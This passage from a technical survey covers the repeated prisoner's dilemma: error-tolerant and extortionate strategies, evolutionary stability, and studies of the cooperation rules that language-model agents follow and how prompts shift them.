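The third requirement gives the rule the same drawback as win-stay, lose-shift. After one accidental defection, the rule keeps exploiting an unconditional cooperator until another error occurs. When errors are rare, it exploits the cooperator for about a third of a long game and averages 3.67 a round over the whole game, while the cooperator averages 2.

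The guarantees require that payoffs satisfy T > R > P > S and that mutual cooperation be better than taking turns exploiting each other. Both players must know their own payoffs and see the same record of moves. Errors must be rare, able to flip either move, and occur many times over the game. If only cooperation can fail, as with most tool calls, a second failure in round 4 of the example would leave both agents defecting permanently. At a 1% failure rate, this happens after about 5,000 rounds on average, so it matters mainly in very long relationships.

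Misreadings cause trouble much sooner than execution errors do. If A misreads one cooperative move as a defection, the agents take turns defecting until an execution error interrupts them. Yi and colleagues therefore claim resilience to misreadings only when misreadings are much rarer than execution errors.

### Enforcement when players misread each other

Observation errors also weaken an extortioner's control. *Extortion under Uncertainty* (Hao, Rong and Zhou, 2014) studies games in which each player receives a private and sometimes mistaken signal of the other's move. A player's payoff in a round depends on its own move and the signal. Zero-determinant strategies can still enforce a linear relation between the players' payoffs, but even when errors are rare, no extortioner can guarantee earning at least as much as its opponent. It can still ensure that any increase in the opponent's payoff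 raises its own by more. As errors become more common, zero-determinant strategies can enforce fewer relations.

*Strategies that enforce linear payoff relationships under observation errors* (Mamiya and Ichinose, 2019) works through examples with T = 1.5, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.5. One extortioner's payoff rises by 15 points for every point its opponent gains. Without errors, it and a constant defector both average 0. If each player misreads 10% of moves, a version adjusted for this error rate averages 0.11 against the defector's 0.24. The misreadings lead the extortioner to cooperate occasionally after mutual defection, which a rival strategy (one that never scores less than its opponent) must never do.

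Tit for tat loses its guarantee of equal payoffs for the same reason. In this game, with 10% of moves misread, it averages 0.10 against a constant defector, who gets 0.27, and 0.90 against an unconditional cooperator, who gets 0.73. The two players' payoffs still follow a linear relation here, but only because T + S equals R + P. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, tit for tat enforces no linear relation once players misread moves.

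Players who want to fix the opponent's payoff also have to adjust for errors. In Mamiya and Ichinose's example, the rule (2/3, 1/3, 2/3, 1/3) holds that payoff at 0.5 without errors, but when players misread 20% of moves, the rule needed is (0.99, 0.74, 0.26, 0.01). The second rule leaves almost no room for further adjustment because two of its probabilities are already close to 0 or 1. An exploiter that commits to a rule before deployment therefore needs a good estimate of the error rate, just as a generous cooperator does.

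## Whether a fixed rule can hold a population

A rule that deters every opponent can still fall out of use if another rule earns slightly more among the same players. Suppose nearly all firms run purchasing agents with one fixed rule, and a few firms try another. Whether the first rule remains common depends on how often the agents make errors, how long their relationships last, how many agents there are, and which new rules appear.

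### Stability against a rare newcomer

Let V(A, B) be the payoff of rule A against rule B. Rule A is an evolutionarily stable strategy if, for every other rule B, either

V(A, A) > V(B, A), or

V(A, A) = V(B, A) and V(A, B) > V(B, B).

While B is rare, nearly every game is against A, so the first comparison usually decides whether B spreads. If the two rules tie on that comparison, the few games against B decide. If no newcomer beats a rule but some tie with it on both comparisons, the rule is only neutrally stable. Those newcomers cannot spread by earning more, but their share can grow by chance.

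In a population of tit-for-tat players at δ = 0.9, games last ten rounds on average, so two of them earn 30 points each per game. A constant defector earns only 14 against them and dies out. An unconditional cooperator earns 30 against tit-for-tat, and both strategies earn 30 against an unconditional cooperator, so neither has an advantage over the other.

Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, argued that every rule without random choices has this weakness. Two rules earn the same if they differ only in how they respond to events that never happen when they play each other. If a third rule enters the population and causes those events, it can give one of the two an advantage. The table shows an example with tit for two tats and suspicious tit for tat, which defects first and then copies the other player's last move.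 Entries are the row player's total payoff at δ = 0.9, without errors.

| | Against tit for tat | Against tit for two tats | Against suspicious tit for tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit for tat** | 30.0 | 30.0 | 23.7 |
| **Tit for two tats** | 30.0 | 30.0 | 27.0 |
| **Suspicious tit for tat** | 26.3 | 32.0 | 10.0 |

Suspicious tit for tat cannot invade a tit-for-tat population on its own, because it earns 26.3 there while the residents earn 30. But if a few suspicious players are present, tit for two tats earns more than tit for tat and starts to spread, which then benefits suspicious tit for tat. Robert Axelrod had argued that reciprocal cooperation was likely to evolve partly because it was evolutionarily stable, and Boyd and Lorberbaum's result removed that reason.

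### Indirect invasion

A newcomer that does as well as the residents can also let in a rule that could not have invaded by itself. García and van Veelen (2016) call this an indirect invasion. Their paper *In and out of equilibrium I* proved that every equilibrium can be invaded this way in error-free games with a high enough continuation probability. Their later paper, *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives one example that leads to cooperation and one that leads away from it.

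A tit-for-tat population can collapse in two steps:

1. Unconditional cooperators enter and earn the same as everyone else. Their share rises and falls by chance.
2. If their share becomes large enough, constant defectors earn more than the cooperators do. At δ = 0.9 this takes a share of about 44%.

The defectors gain at first by exploiting the unconditional cooperators, but once those are gone, tit for tat recovers if it still makes up more than about 6% of the population.

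A population of constant defectors can be invaded in a similar way. Suspicious tit for tat never cooperates with a defector or with another copy of itself, so it earns the same as the defectors and can become more common by random drift. A rule that cooperates twice and then copies the other player can then invade. It loses 1.9 points a game against defectors, but its opening moves lead to lasting cooperation with suspicious tit for tat. At δ = 0.9, this rule earns more than the defectors once about 10% of the population plays suspicious tit for tat.

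Chance is less likely to open these paths in larger populations. A single newcomer that scores the same as everyone else has a 1/k probability of reaching k copies before dying out. In a population of 100, an unconditional cooperator would have a 1 in 44 probability of reaching the share at which defectors can invade. In a population of 10,000, the probability would be 1 in 4,400. An earlier working paper, *In and Out of Equilibrium*, cautions that the rules needed for these steps may be rare among all possible rules.

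García and van Veelen tested the theory with simulations in which each player's rule was a small machine. A mutation could add or delete one of the machine's internal states, or change a move or a transition between states, so any rule of this kind could eventually appear. The populations had 512 or 1,024 players, δ was 0.75 and the payoffs were 4, 3, 1 and 0. Average payoffs rose and fell as the populations moved between cooperation and defection. Earlier simulations by other researchers, including one in which players made mistakes, had produced similar cycles.

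García and van Veelen conclude in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* that more sophisticated rules would not stop the cycles, and that the way new rules arise matters more than sophistication for the level of cooperation. This is a reason to be careful in applying their simulations to AI agents, because developers rarely create rules by changing one transition in a small machine at random. They copy known rules or have a language model write new ones, and both practices make some new rules far more common than others.

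### How errors break the ties

Boyd answered the 1987 result himself in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989). If players always have some chance of making a mistake, every possible history occurs sooner or later, so rules that differ in any situation earn different payoffs. Under these conditions, a rule is evolutionarily stable if it is the single best reply to itself after every possible history.

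Tit for tat fails this test. After one accidental defection, a tit-for-tat player that retaliates receives payoffs of 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. If it forgave instead, it would earn 3 in every round, which is worth more whenever δ exceeds 2/3. Below 2/3, tit for tat does not deter defection in the first place.

Boyd shows that contrite tit for tat, a modified version of tit for tat, does pass, because the player at fault does best to accept punishment and the other does best to punish. Always defect also passes, because against an opponent that always defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0, whatever happened in earlier rounds. Suspicious tit for tat, which tied with always defect when there were no errors, now loses to it because it responds to each accidental cooperation by cooperating, with no benefit to itself. At ε = 1%, this lowers its score by about 0.01 points a round.

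Many other rules are also stable, including some that are only partly cooperative. Maskin (2009), in *Evolution, Cooperation, and Repeated Games*, describes a rule that alternates between cooperation and defection and defects forever once either player breaks the pattern. With the standard payoffs, two players using this rule average 2 points a round. For any δ above about 0.71, neither gains by departing from the rule, whatever the earlier moves were, so it passes Boyd's test at a fixed δ. Errors therefore make stable cooperation possible, but they do not rule out stable defection or stable partial cooperation.

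### Selection for forgiveness

In a tit-for-tat population without errors, unconditional cooperators spread only by chance. When players make errors and games are long, unconditional cooperators spread because they avoid cycles of retaliation and so earn more. At an error rate of ε = 1%, tit-for-tat players average 2.25 points a round with one another, while an unconditional cooperator among them averages 2.96.

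This advantage shrinks as the residents become more forgiving. If they play generous tit for tat and errors are rare, it disappears at q = 1/3, the limit on safe generosity. This is because a newcomer that defects gains the same 2 points now but risks losing 3 in the next round.

The table shows average payoffs per round in very long games at ε = 1%.

| Residents' q | Residents with one another | Unconditional cooperator among them | Constant defector among them |
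|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (tit for tat) | 2.25 | 2.96 | 1.07 |
| 0.1 | 2.91 | 2.96 | 1.46 |
| 1/3 | 2.97 | 2.97 | 2.36 |
| 0.6 | 2.98 | 2.98 | 3.39 |

Above q = 1/3, any newcomer that cooperates a little less than the residents earns more than they do. Some of these newcomers merely forgive less often, and their spread brings the population back towards the limit. Others defect without provocation, and cooperation declines as they spread. Above about 1/2, even newcomers that always defect earn more than the residents. Selection can also favour a large change in strategy when the residents' rule is well within the safe range. At q = 0.1, unconditional cooperators already earn more than the residents, and if they become common enough, defectors can enter.

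A rule can keep its population from drifting towards unconditional cooperation by earning more than unconditional cooperators do. Yi and colleagues required their memory-two rule to exploit unconditional cooperators for this reason, and win-stay, lose-shift exploits them too. This exploitation also makes both rules unfair to a naive partner.

Contrite tit for tat avoids this unfairness but offers weaker protection. An unconditional cooperator among contrite players never punishes, so it misses out on 2 points each time a resident defects by mistake. At ε = 1%, the cooperator averages 2.96 points a round and the residents average 2.98.

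Any positive error rate breaks ties, but the differences it creates are small when errors are rare. At ε = 0.1%, the contrite players' advantage is only 0.002 points a round, or about 0.02 out of 30 in a ten-round game. Selection has little effect when relative payoff differences are much smaller than 1/N, where N is the population size, so in a population of 100 the number of unconditional cooperators would drift almost as freely as if the strategies had tied.

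More frequent errors create larger differences between rules but make cooperation less valuable and retaliation less reliable. At an error rate of one half, all rules play at random and tie again. A good error-correcting rule is therefore more likely to survive at a low but noticeable error rate than at either extreme.

### Why long games favour rules that forgive

A stable rule resists newcomers that are rare enough, but how rare they have to be can vary greatly. Suppose everyone always defects, and some users switch to grim trigger in games that last n rounds on average, without errors. A grim-trigger player loses 1 point against each defector. Against its own kind it earns 3n, while a defector would earn n + 4. It therefore does better than the defectors once its share exceeds

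1/(2n − 3).

Always defect remains stable in games of 4, 10 and 100 rounds, but the share of cooperative agents needed to displace it falls from 20% to 6% to 0.5% as the games get longer.

Dal Bó and Pujals (2020), in *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation*, look for rules that do not become fragile in this way. They say a rule has a "uniformly large basin of attraction" if it can repel newcomers who make up some fixed share of the population, however patient the players are and whatever finite mix of rules the newcomers use. Errors must be rare, and the error rate a rule must tolerate may shrink as games get longer.

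They prove that no unforgiving rule meets this standard. A rule is unforgiving if some history of play makes it defect forever. A newcomer can invade if it plays like the residents until that history occurs and then cooperates once. If the other player also cooperates, the newcomer continues as a grim-trigger player. Otherwise it defects. From this point on, the residents behave like always defect and the newcomer like grim trigger, so the newcomer needs the same small share of the population as before. The probability of the triggering error does not affect this share, because the newcomer's losses and gains both come after the error. Grim trigger cooperates fully until the first mistake, but it fails because it is unforgiving.

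In 1990, Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved an earlier version of this result, showing that evolutionarily stable rules must cooperate fully in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with mistakes. Maskin illustrates the argument with the alternating rule described above. Once a mistake breaks the pattern, a newcomer can offer cooperation for one round and continue if the other player accepts. Two newcomers then cooperate for the rest of the game, while the residents keep defecting.

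This seems to contradict Boyd, whose stable rules include always defect. The results differ because of how much players care about a single round. According to Bernergård (2010), Fudenberg and Maskin's *Evolution and Cooperation in Noisy Repeated Games* assumes that players care only about their long-run average payoff, so a failed offer of cooperation doesn't reduce it. The paper also assumes that mistakes matter only for breaking ties and that each rule has a finite number of internal states. In Boyd's setting, a player loses a point when an offer fails, which is enough to defeat a very rare newcomer. Real agents lose something too, but in long relationships the loss is small compared with the possible gain.

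*Culture, Cooperation, and Repeated Games* (Maskin, 2010) applies the same argument to misread moves. That version is less convincing for AI agents, because a player who misreads a move may notice the broken pattern one round before the other player does, and the two could then offer to cooperate in different rounds.

Dal Bó and Pujals go further than Fudenberg and Maskin by allowing several new rules to arrive at once and placing no limit on their complexity. The number of new rules matters because two can succeed together even if each would fail alone, as in Boyd and Lorberbaum's argument. Dal Bó and Pujals prove that checking all pairs of new rules is enough. Their strongest result about cooperation is that any symmetric rule with a uniformly large basin must return to full cooperation after every history. A symmetric rule responds to what happened but not to who did it.

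Win-stay, lose-shift qualifies when the payoffs are suitable, as do trigger rules that punish a deviation for a set number of rounds and then return to cooperation. With the standard payoffs, win-stay, lose-shift barely deters defection even in an endless game. A trigger rule with two rounds of punishment deters it more strongly, because a defector gains 2 points and then loses 4. Like contrition, the trigger rule needs a shared record, so that both players start and end the punishment together.

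The guarantee is weaker for asymmetric rules. If two copies of a rule spend up to a share c of a long game with one exploiting the other, the rule can have a uniformly large basin only if the copies average at least R − c(T − S), or 3 − 5c with the standard payoffs. For a rule that recovers within a few rounds, c is close to zero, so the bound is close to full cooperation. For rules that alternate for long periods, the bound can be too low to exclude anything. Dal Bó and Pujals leave open whether an inefficient asymmetric rule could be robust. Their analysis covers only deterministic rules, so it does not show how well generous tit for tat would do.

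### Generous rules in finite populations

*From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2013) studies generous zero-determinant strategies, which forgive at random and accept the larger share of any loss from incomplete cooperation. In all but the smallest populations, these strategies resist replacement by other rules and can replace any non-cooperative zero-determinant strategy through selection. When other kinds of rule can also evolve, selection still favours generous ones disproportionately, and in some conditions they do better than win-stay, lose-shift.

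A rule can spread even if it earns less than its opponents. For example, the unbending rule (1, 1/8, 1, 1/4), a generous zero-determinant strategy, earns 1.40 against an extortioner with χ = 3, while the extortioner earns 2.20. But two unbending players earn 3 each, and two extortioners earn only 1 each. The table gives each player's average payoff against everyone else in the population, without errors.

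| Population size | One extortioner among unbending players | Each unbending player | One unbending player among extortioners | Each extortioner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.20 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 2.20 |
| 3 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 1.40 | 1.60 |
| 5 | 2.20 | 2.60 | 1.40 | 1.30 |
| 10 | 2.20 | 2.82 | 1.40 | 1.13 |

With two players, the extortioner outscores the unbending player. With four or more, unbending residents earn more than a lone extortioner, and with five or more, a lone unbending player earns more than the extortioners around it. Being outscored in a single match matters less as the population grows, because each player's average depends more on how the residents treat one another.

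Constant defectors are harder to displace. A lone unbending player earns 0.78 a round against them, while they earn 1 a round against one another. In a large population, unbending players do better than defectors only when they make up more than one sixth of the population. Tit for tat needs a far smaller share in a long game, because it loses only the first round to each defector. A generous rule can therefore be good at holding a population but poor at taking one over from defectors.

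The results about which rules last differ mainly because their assumptions do.

| Result | Errors | Length of games | Population and newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every equilibrium can be left by indirect invasion (García and van Veelen) | None | Long enough, with discounting | Finite, so tied newcomers can drift |
| Many rules are stable, including always defect (Boyd) | Any positive rate | Fixed δ | Very large, with one rare newcomer |
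| Stable rules cooperate fully (Fudenberg and Maskin) | Vanishingly rare | Endless, and only the average counts | Very large, with one rare newcomer and a finite number of internal states per rule |
| Robust rules forgive, and symmetric ones cooperate fully (Dal Bó and Pujals) | Rare, more so in longer games | Very long | Very large, with any finite mix of deterministic rules up to a fixed share |

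For deployed agents, how large an invasion a rule can withstand probably matters more than whether it is formally stable, because new agents seldom arrive one at a time. If a provider with a fifth of the market switches its agents to a new rule overnight, a guarantee against very rare newcomers offers little protection. A large switch to a reciprocal rule could also help cooperation start, by displacing defectors that would have outlasted a few scattered cooperators.

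### When learning rules compete

Agents that retrain between games have no fixed strategy, but a developer may still fix how they learn. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, compared two ways of learning. A selfish learner repeatedly tries a small change to its memory-one strategy and keeps the change if its own payoff rises. The alternative, which they call fairness-mediated team learning, mostly keeps changes that raise the players' total payoff when their payoffs are close, and changes that narrow the gap when their payoffs are far apart.

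The researchers paired learners that started with random strategies in a game where cooperation cost 1 and gave the other player 2. They let each pair adjust until neither player had accepted a change for 10,000 steps, and repeated this 100,000 times. Only about 6% of the pairs of selfish learners ended in mutual cooperation, and most ended in mutual defection. When a team learner replaced one of the selfish learners, most pairs cooperated.

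The team learner can even lead a selfish learner out of mutual defection. While both defect, their payoffs are equal but low, so the team learner tries to raise the total by cooperating occasionally. It loses points at first. Later, its cooperation comes to depend on the other player's, and eventually the selfish learner earns more by cooperating too. In simulations that started with both players always defecting, these mixed pairs reliably escaped mutual defection at every benefit-to-cost ratio tested, while pairs of selfish learners never did.

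McAvoy and colleagues then let players switch their way of learning based on the payoffs it had earned. When players changed learning rules about as often as strategies, selfish learning won. When they changed learning rules more slowly, team learners repeatedly invaded, and selfish learning was unstable in most of the classic two-player games. A likely reason is that team learners lose out at first by cooperating before their opponents have adapted, so an early comparison includes that loss but misses most of the later benefit.

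Team learning can get stuck in an outcome that is fair but poor for both players if neither can raise the total alone. This sometimes happened even between two team learners in stag hunt games, where cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator but not to a defector. The method also requires knowing the other player's payoff. A purchasing agent would have to estimate what its forecast is worth to the other firm, and that firm could gain by understating the value.

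A company choosing between training objectives would face the same timing problem. If it compared earnings after a few weeks, it would probably choose the selfish objective, even when the team objective would earn more once the other agents had retrained.

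## The rules language models follow in repeated games

A developer who writes a strategy in code knows how the agent will respond to a defection, but has to find out how a language model that chooses each move as it plays will respond. Watching live games may not help, because if both models always cooperate, the developer never sees how either would treat a mistake. In Pal and colleagues' open-ended live games, all five models cooperated in every round.

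### Five inferred rules

Pal and colleagues avoided this problem by asking each model directly for its moves. In the prompt, they called the two options L and R, gave the standard payoffs, described the last round and allowed no explanation. They chose settings that make a model's output nearly deterministic. The table shows what share of the 50 answers to each question were cooperative.

| Model | First round | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Closest known rule |
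|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Forgiver |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.82 | 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.42 | Noisy win-stay, lose-shift |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Grim trigger |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.54 | 1 | Between Forgiver and win-stay, lose-shift |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.98 | 0.56 | Generous tit for tat |

All five rules keep cooperating after mutual cooperation, and four always defect right after being exploited. The five rules differ mainly in what they do after exploiting the other player and after mutual defection.

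Pal and colleagues classify all five rules as partners in a game that never ends, because no opponent can average more than 3 a round against them. The rules of Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 qualify only because the definition allows ties. Both always cooperate after mutual defection, so a constant defector alternates between 5 and 1 and averages exactly 3. If each round has a 1% chance of being the last, the defector averages 3.01, because the 5 comes first, and neither rule is still an equilibrium. Gemini's rule also stops being an equilibrium, because it sometimes opens with a defection and a player who always opens with cooperation does better against it. Only the rules of GPT-4o and Llama remain equilibria.

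These failures are small. Pal and colleagues drew a million memory-one opponents at random for games with a 1% chance of ending after each round. About 2% of them earned more against Claude's rule than that rule earns against itself. The share was 0.8% for GPT-5 and less than 0.01% for Gemini.

### One error in each rule

Pal and colleagues assumed that players make no execution errors. The following calculation uses the exact probabilities from their supplement, but it is not theirs. In it, two copies of a rule are cooperating when one defects by accident, and no further errors occur.

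As with the memory-one strategies discussed earlier, the entries for CD and DC determine what happens after only one player defects. After mutual defection, both players cooperate with probability p4², where p4 is the entry for DD. The last column of the table gives the average payoff in a very long game with an error rate of 1%.

| Model | After one accidental defection | Average rounds until both cooperate | Points the pair loses | Payoff at ε = 1% |
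|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Permanent mutual defection | Never | 4 a round | 1.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | The players take turns defecting | Never | 1 a round | 2.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mostly mutual defection, then cooperation | 9.5 | 26.5 in total | 2.78 |
| GPT-5 | A few rounds of alternation, one of mutual defection, then cooperation | 3.2 | 6.2 in total | 2.94 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Alternation until one player forgives | 3.9 | 4.1 in total | 2.96 |

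Gemini's rule recovers slowly from mutual defection because both players have to cooperate in the same round. After mutual defection, each cooperates 42% of the time, so both cooperate only 18% of the time. A player who cooperates alone is exploited and goes back to defecting.

After an error, two copies of GPT-5's rule take turns defecting, as under Forgiver, until the player who has just defected alone defects again. Both then defect once and return to cooperation, as under win-stay, lose-shift. Llama's rule takes slightly longer to recover, but its players lose less because they spend almost no time in mutual defection.

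A model that never cooperated in 50 trials may still have a nonzero probability of cooperating, since the 95% interval runs up to 7%. If Claude Sonnet 4 forgave 7% of exploitations, two copies would recover in about 14 rounds on average. GPT-4o's rule is less sensitive to this uncertainty. Even if it cooperated 7% of the time after each of the three outcomes involving a defection, two copies would take about 200 rounds to recover.

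A larger uncertainty is that the prompt never mentioned mistakes. *Playing repeated games with large language models*, by Akata, Schulz and colleagues, found that an older model, GPT-4, never cooperated again after the other player defected once. According to Pal and colleagues' summary, GPT-4 would resume cooperating if the prompt said that the other player could make mistakes. A developer might get a more forgiving agent from any of the five models by warning it that tool calls sometimes fail.

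### Showing the models one more round

Pal and colleagues repeated the questions with the last two rounds in the prompt. Some of the resulting rules recover much worse than the one-round versions. Running the same single error through them gives these results:

- Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o end in permanent mutual defection.
- Claude Sonnet 4 enters a four-round cycle. The players both defect in every other round and take turns exploiting each other in between, for an average of 1.75 points a round instead of 2.5.
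- GPT-5 recovers in about six rounds on average.
- Llama 3.3 70B recovers within two rounds.

Llama's two-round rule recovers best from error but is also one of the easiest to exploit. It resembles tit for two tats and has the same weakness. An opponent that defects every other round would average 3.7 points against it and leave it with 1.7. Pal and colleagues accordingly find that Llama's rule is not an equilibrium, while those of Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 are partners.

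The length of the history mattered in older models too. In the preprint of *Nicer Than Humans* (2024), Llama 2 learned within 5 to 10 rounds to defect against an opponent that always defected. It kept defecting when it could see only the last ten rounds, but drifted back to full cooperation after round 50 when it could see the whole history. The published version (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2025) describes Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 as more cooperative than people, and Llama 3 as exploitative unless its opponent always cooperated. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that longer recall reduces cooperation in newer models, although Llama 3.3 70B was among those that cooperated consistently. An agent's rule may therefore change as its log grows, even if the developer changes nothing.

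### Changing the length of the game and the payoffs

A sensible player forgives less when the game is likely to end soon. Pal and colleagues tested whether models do this by adding a sentence to the prompt that gave the probability of the game ending after each round. They used four probabilities, from 1% to 50%. Claude Sonnet 4 played Forgiver at all of them. At 50%, when games last two rounds on average, a constant defector would earn 3.67 a round against that rule. Llama 3.3 70B played grim trigger, or very nearly so, at all four probabilities. Grim trigger suited each of them, but the model switched to it whenever the prompt mentioned an ending probability, regardless of its size.

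GPT-5 adjusted in the expected direction as the ending probability rose. Its chance of cooperating after exploiting the other player fell from 86% to 18%, and its chance after mutual defection fell from 100% to 64%. Gemini 2.5 Pro also adjusted, cooperating less often in the first round. Neither model adjusted enough to make its rule an equilibrium. GPT-4o's chance of cooperating after mutual defection rose and fell without a clear pattern. The older GPT-4 reacted much more strongly, defecting in every round when Akata and colleagues gave it any ending probability, however small.

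Most of the models distinguished a repeated game from a single one. When the prompt ruled out any further interaction, Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated in 50 trials, Gemini cooperated in eight, and Llama cooperated in all 50.

Pal and colleagues also varied how much a player gave up by cooperating. Cooperating gave the other player 10, while defecting gave the defector x. Mutual cooperation therefore gave each player 10, mutual defection gave each x, and a lone defector got 10 + x while a lone cooperator got 0. Claude Sonnet 4 played Forgiver for every x from 1 to 9. A constant defector averages 5 + x against Forgiver, which is more than the 10 from mutual cooperation when x is above 5. At x = 9, the defector would average 14 and Forgiver 4.5.

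The other models became less cooperative overall as the cost rose, though not always steadily. Llama forgave exploitation in 43 of 50 trials at x = 1, 5 of 50 at x = 5, and 22 of 50 at x = 8.

Multiplying all four payoffs by the same number should not change how agents play, because the thresholds for δ and q depend only on ratios of payoff differences. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* tested this prediction. The researchers trained classifiers to recognise rules such as tit for tat and win-stay, lose-shift in sequences of moves, then applied them to games between language models. A classifier cannot distinguish tit for tat from always cooperate in a game without defections, so the labels need some caution. Higher stakes shifted models from defection towards cooperative strategies, and the language of the prompt mattered about as much as the choice of model.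 If play changes with the scale of the payoffs, a test with small sums may not predict how an agent will behave in a contract worth millions.

### Adding one sentence

Pal and colleagues found much larger changes when they added one sentence about the goal. The table lists the closest rule in each case.

| Added sentence | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
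| "Exploit the other agent as much as possible" | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect |
| "Think about winning" | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Grim trigger | Grim trigger |
| "Maximize your own number of points" | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Win-stay, lose-shift | Grim trigger |
| "Think about fair outcomes" | Forgiver | Always cooperate | Forgiver | Forgiver | Forgiver |
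| "Be a saint" | Always cooperate | Always cooperate | Always cooperate | Always cooperate | Forgiver |

The third row is the most relevant to commercial agents, because a firm could easily give its purchasing agent that instruction. Three of the five models responded by defecting from the first round, although two such agents playing each other earn 1 point each a round instead of the 3 they would earn by cooperating. The models seem to have treated maximising their own points as a reason to defect at once, even in a game of several rounds.

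Cooperative instructions, by contrast, can leave a model open to exploitation. When told to score many points without exploiting the other player, Claude and GPT-4o cooperated unconditionally, so a constant defector could earn 5 points a round against them. When told to seek fair outcomes, both still retaliated almost every time the other player exploited them. All five models cooperate fully with their own copies under either wording, so testing an agent against its copies would not reveal this difference. A developer who wants a cooperative agent should also check how a friendly instruction changes its response to exploitation.

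Information about the other player can also affect how much a model cooperates. Cuhel, Za and Panos, in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven models. The models appeared to cooperate more with copies of themselves, but they cooperated just as much with a stranger whose choices seemed correlated with theirs. A memory-one rule depends only on the previous round and leaves out such beliefs, so a rule inferred from play against one opponent might not hold against another.

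### A tournament of the inferred rules

Pal and colleagues entered the inferred rules in tournaments under 15 conditions (the baseline, one neutral instruction, four ending probabilities and nine values of x). In their text, they report that Claude Sonnet 4's rule ranked first in 12 of them when each rule also played a copy of itself, but the scores in their supplement support only seven first places, including ties. In the baseline tournament, GPT-5's rule finished ahead of Claude's, with 14.9793 points to 14.9792.

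The tournaments had no errors, so they are weak evidence about how well the rules recover from them. In the baseline, the four rules that open with cooperation earned exactly 3 a round from one another, so their totals differed only because of games against Gemini's rule, which defects in the first round 18% of the time. When cooperation required a large sacrifice, opening with a defection became an advantage. At x = 9, Gemini's rule defected in the first round 90% of the time and finished first, while Claude's Forgiver finished last.

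The rules that models produced under competitive instructions did not always win either. When models were told to maximise points, the three that defected scored 6.78 each and Llama's grim trigger scored 8.97. Grim trigger lost narrowly to each defector but scored 3 points a round against GPT-5 and against a copy of itself.

### Twenty-five models compared

For *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Felipe Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, ten of which were cooperation games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. The models knew how long each game would last. Across the cooperation games, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5%. The table also shows how often models cooperated in response to the other player's last move.

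| Model | Overall | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.4% | 64.8% | 4.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Cooperation rates differed greatly between model versions from the same developer. They fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% in GPT-5 Mini, and rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash. A firm that updates its agent's model could therefore turn a cooperative agent into an uncooperative one without noticing.

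The overall cooperation rates are less reliable for comparing models from different groups. Sixteen mostly smaller models played one another as well as scripted opponents, while nine frontier models played only scripted opponents, with one run of each combination. A model that reciprocates cooperates less when it meets more defectors, so part of the gap between the groups may reflect their opponents.

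Affonso suggests that forgiveness rates of 4% to 9% keep the more cooperative models from getting locked into mutual defection after one defection. This seems optimistic for a ten-round game, because if both players forgave 4.5% of defections, one accidental defection would lead to about 21 more on average.

Models with similar overall cooperation rates behaved differently in the final round. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in round 10, when retaliation was no longer possible. Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate fell from 54.1% in round 9 to zero in round 10. Affonso interprets continued cooperation in the last round as cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that the models may not have reasoned backwards from the end.

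Affonso found that Llama 3.3 70B cooperated slightly more after defection than after cooperation, whereas Pal and colleagues inferred that it played a generous version of tit for tat. Knowing when the game would end is unlikely to explain the difference, since Llama cooperated in every round when Pal and colleagues told it that a game would last exactly ten rounds. Affonso used a setting that makes answers more random, pooled the prisoner's dilemma with other games, and could change which letter stood for cooperation from one round to the next. A model that followed the letters instead of the payoffs would then appear to reciprocate badly.

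### Cooperation that does not adapt

A model can also respond to its opponent while following a fixed rule. Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, switched the opponent's strategy in the middle of a game and found that models responded within a few rounds. Tit for tat, a fixed rule, would respond in one, so this result doesn't show that the models adapted their rules. To test for that, researchers have to change the incentives and check whether the rule changes.

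Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) did this with a different game in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*. Six players each start with 40 units and contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. The target is 120 units, or 20 per player if shared equally. If the pool falls short, all players lose their remaining units with probability p. The group does best by contributing nothing if p is below one half, and by reaching the target exactly if p is above one half.

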